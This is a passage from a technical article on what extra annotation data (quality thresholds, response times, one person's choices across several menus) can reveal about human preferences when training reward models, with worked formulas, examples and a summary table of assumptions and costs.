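| Known types, with plenty of data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices helped with the two opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but the models were still far less accurate than those trained with known types.

Collecting many pairwise labels from each person would also work, but the labels must cover at least as many different pairs as the reward model has features. A model with 1,000 features requires at least 1,000 pairs per person. For each pair, the analyst needs the probability that the person chooses one option over the other, which a single label is not enough to estimate.

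### Quality thresholds

All of these additions still compare responses with one another. Annotators could also judge a response on its own, for example by saying whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Fang and colleagues use two such thresholds, or anchors, to fit a Gaussian reward model, which gives each response a normal distribution of utility with mean r and standard deviation s. The probability that response 1 beats response 2 is

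Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves this unchanged, as does adding a constant to every mean. Pairwise comparisons therefore can't determine either the scale or the level of the rewards.

Suppose the thresholds are t₁ and t₂, with t₁ < t₂, and a response passes them with probabilities q₁ and q₂. Let z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂). Then

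s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s × z₁.

For example, set the threshold for "acceptable" at 0 and the threshold for "good" at 1:

| Response | At least acceptable | Good | Mean r | Standard deviation s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 84.1% | 30.9% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| b | 69.1% | 50.0% | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Response b has the higher mean, but people disagree about it much more. The model predicts that b beats a 56% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model would represent that result as a small difference in reward, without capturing the difference in spread.

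If "acceptable" and "good" mean the same thing for every prompt, the thresholds also put a medical answer and a poem on the same scale, as the money amounts in Whitfill and Slocum's experiment were meant to do. Assuming the words have the same meaning for every prompt is a strong assumption, since people may expect more of a medical answer. The method also assumes a normal distribution, and its formula for win rates assumes that a person's utilities for the two responses are independent.

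In their experiments, Fang and colleagues got the anchor labels from other models rather than from annotators. They took scores from an existing reward model, Skywork, or from DeepSeek-V4 models acting as judges, and set the thresholds at a low and a high percentile of those scores. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, a model trained on MultiPref reached 80.4% accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark, compared with 71.7% for a Bradley–Terry model. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, it scored slightly lower than the Bradley–Terry model (58.2% versus 59.3%). Using only half the anchor labels made little difference.

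These labels import the judge's values. Human comparisons don't determine the overall level or scale of the rewards, so both come entirely from the judge. If the judge gives each response a single score, it either passes or fails the response, so q₁ and q₂ don't represent shares of people. The standard deviation then partly reflects how hard the judge's verdict is to predict from the response, rather than how much people disagree. Part of the gain in accuracy may come from learning what a stronger model prefers. Collecting threshold labels from several annotators for a sample of responses would show how much the judge's values matter.

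### Response times

Annotation software can record how long people take to choose, at almost no extra cost. People usually decide faster when one option is much better. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) use this pattern in *Time Will Tell* to infer preferences without assuming a particular noise distribution.

Suppose people choose x over y with probability p. Let F_x(t) be the share of choices of x that they make by time t, and F_y(t) the same for y. If

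F_y(t) ≤ [p/(1 − p)] × F_x(t) for every t,

then the mean utility of x is at least as high as that of y. Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives a simpler reading: at every moment, at least as many people have already chosen x as have chosen y.

To see why this works, let D be the utility of x minus the utility of y on a random occasion. Larger gaps produce faster choices, so the choices made by a given time are those where D is above some threshold g or below −g. The condition therefore means that, for every g, D is at least as likely to be above g as below −g. The average of D is the integral of P(D > g) − P(D < −g) over positive g, so it can't be negative.

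Suppose 60 of 100 people choose a. If the running count of choices for a stays ahead of the count for b from the first second to the last, a has at least as high a mean utility. But if the 40 people who choose b all answer within a second and the 60 who choose a take three seconds, b is ahead at first. The analyst then can't rank the two responses, because the 40 may prefer b much more strongly than the 60 prefer a. In the earlier 70–30 population, where the vote is misleading, this test would also not rank a above b.

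If utility gaps are also symmetric around their mean, response times can rank two responses that nobody has compared directly. Suppose people choose z over x 80% of the time and z over y 80% of the time. For each pair, find the moment when 20% of all participants have already chosen z. By symmetry, the utility gap that produces a choice at that moment is twice the mean gap. If the moment comes after 2 seconds for x and 1.2 seconds for y, z's mean gap over x is smaller than its mean gap over y, so x is better than y.

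Xing measured how much response times reveal in the experiment with tilted bars, where the true gaps were known. Each choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, which is far more than the choice did but still little, since identifying which of the four possible sizes was correct could take up to 2 bits.

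Response times are harder to interpret for text, because long answers take longer to read and some annotators read faster than others. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that the same relation between gaps and times holds for every choice they pool. *ResponseRank* relaxes this assumption by comparing times only within groups of similar labels, such as those from one annotator, and by using only the order of the times. In simulations, its method matched a Bradley–Terry model while using 61–83% as much data. However, the simulated times followed the pattern that the method assumes, and the language-model experiments used agreement between annotators instead of response times.

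### One person's choices from several menus

The easiest addition may be to record which labels came from the same person. Fishburn's two populations give identical choices from every menu, but we can tell them apart by asking each annotator to choose between a and b and also between c and d.

Lin proves that this works for any kind of preference. If an analyst can observe how often people make each combination of choices across any number of menus, only one distribution over preferences fits. Lin calls observing all such combinations far-fetched, but observing a few can be enough when the possible preferences are limited. For example, ordinary choice data can fit several distributions over weighted expected utility preferences with three prizes, but only one fits if the analyst also knows how often people make each combination of choices across any three pairs of lotteries.

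Collecting an annotator's full ranking is practical when the list of responses is short. An annotator with a fixed ranking of ten responses can reveal it in at most 25 comparisons, by inserting each response into a sorted list, instead of comparing all 45 pairs. The annotator must keep the same ranking throughout. If people draw a new ranking for every choice, their choices from different menus are independent, and linking them adds no information. Repeated labels can help check this, because they show how often people change their minds. Even a complete set of rankings can't determine mean utility.

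| Added data | What becomes identified | Main assumptions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels from one person on the same pair | Persistent disagreement about that pair | The two labels are independent | A second label from some annotators |
| An option to abstain | How often people have no strict preference | People abstain only when they have no preference | Fewer usable comparisons |
| Many labels from one person on the same pair | The order of mean utilities | Logistic choices with the same known β for everyone | Repeats in proportion to log(1/Δ) |
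| One choice from three responses per person | The distribution of feature weights | Linear rewards, logit noise and continuously varying features | Reading a third response |
| Two quality thresholds | The mean and spread of each response's reward | Normal utilities and thresholds with a fixed meaning | Several judgments of each response |
| Response times | The order of two mean utilities, if the timing condition holds | Larger gaps always produce faster choices | Recording times and allowing for reading speed |
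| One person's choices from several menus | The distribution over rankings, given enough menus | Each person keeps one ranking | Several linked labels per person |
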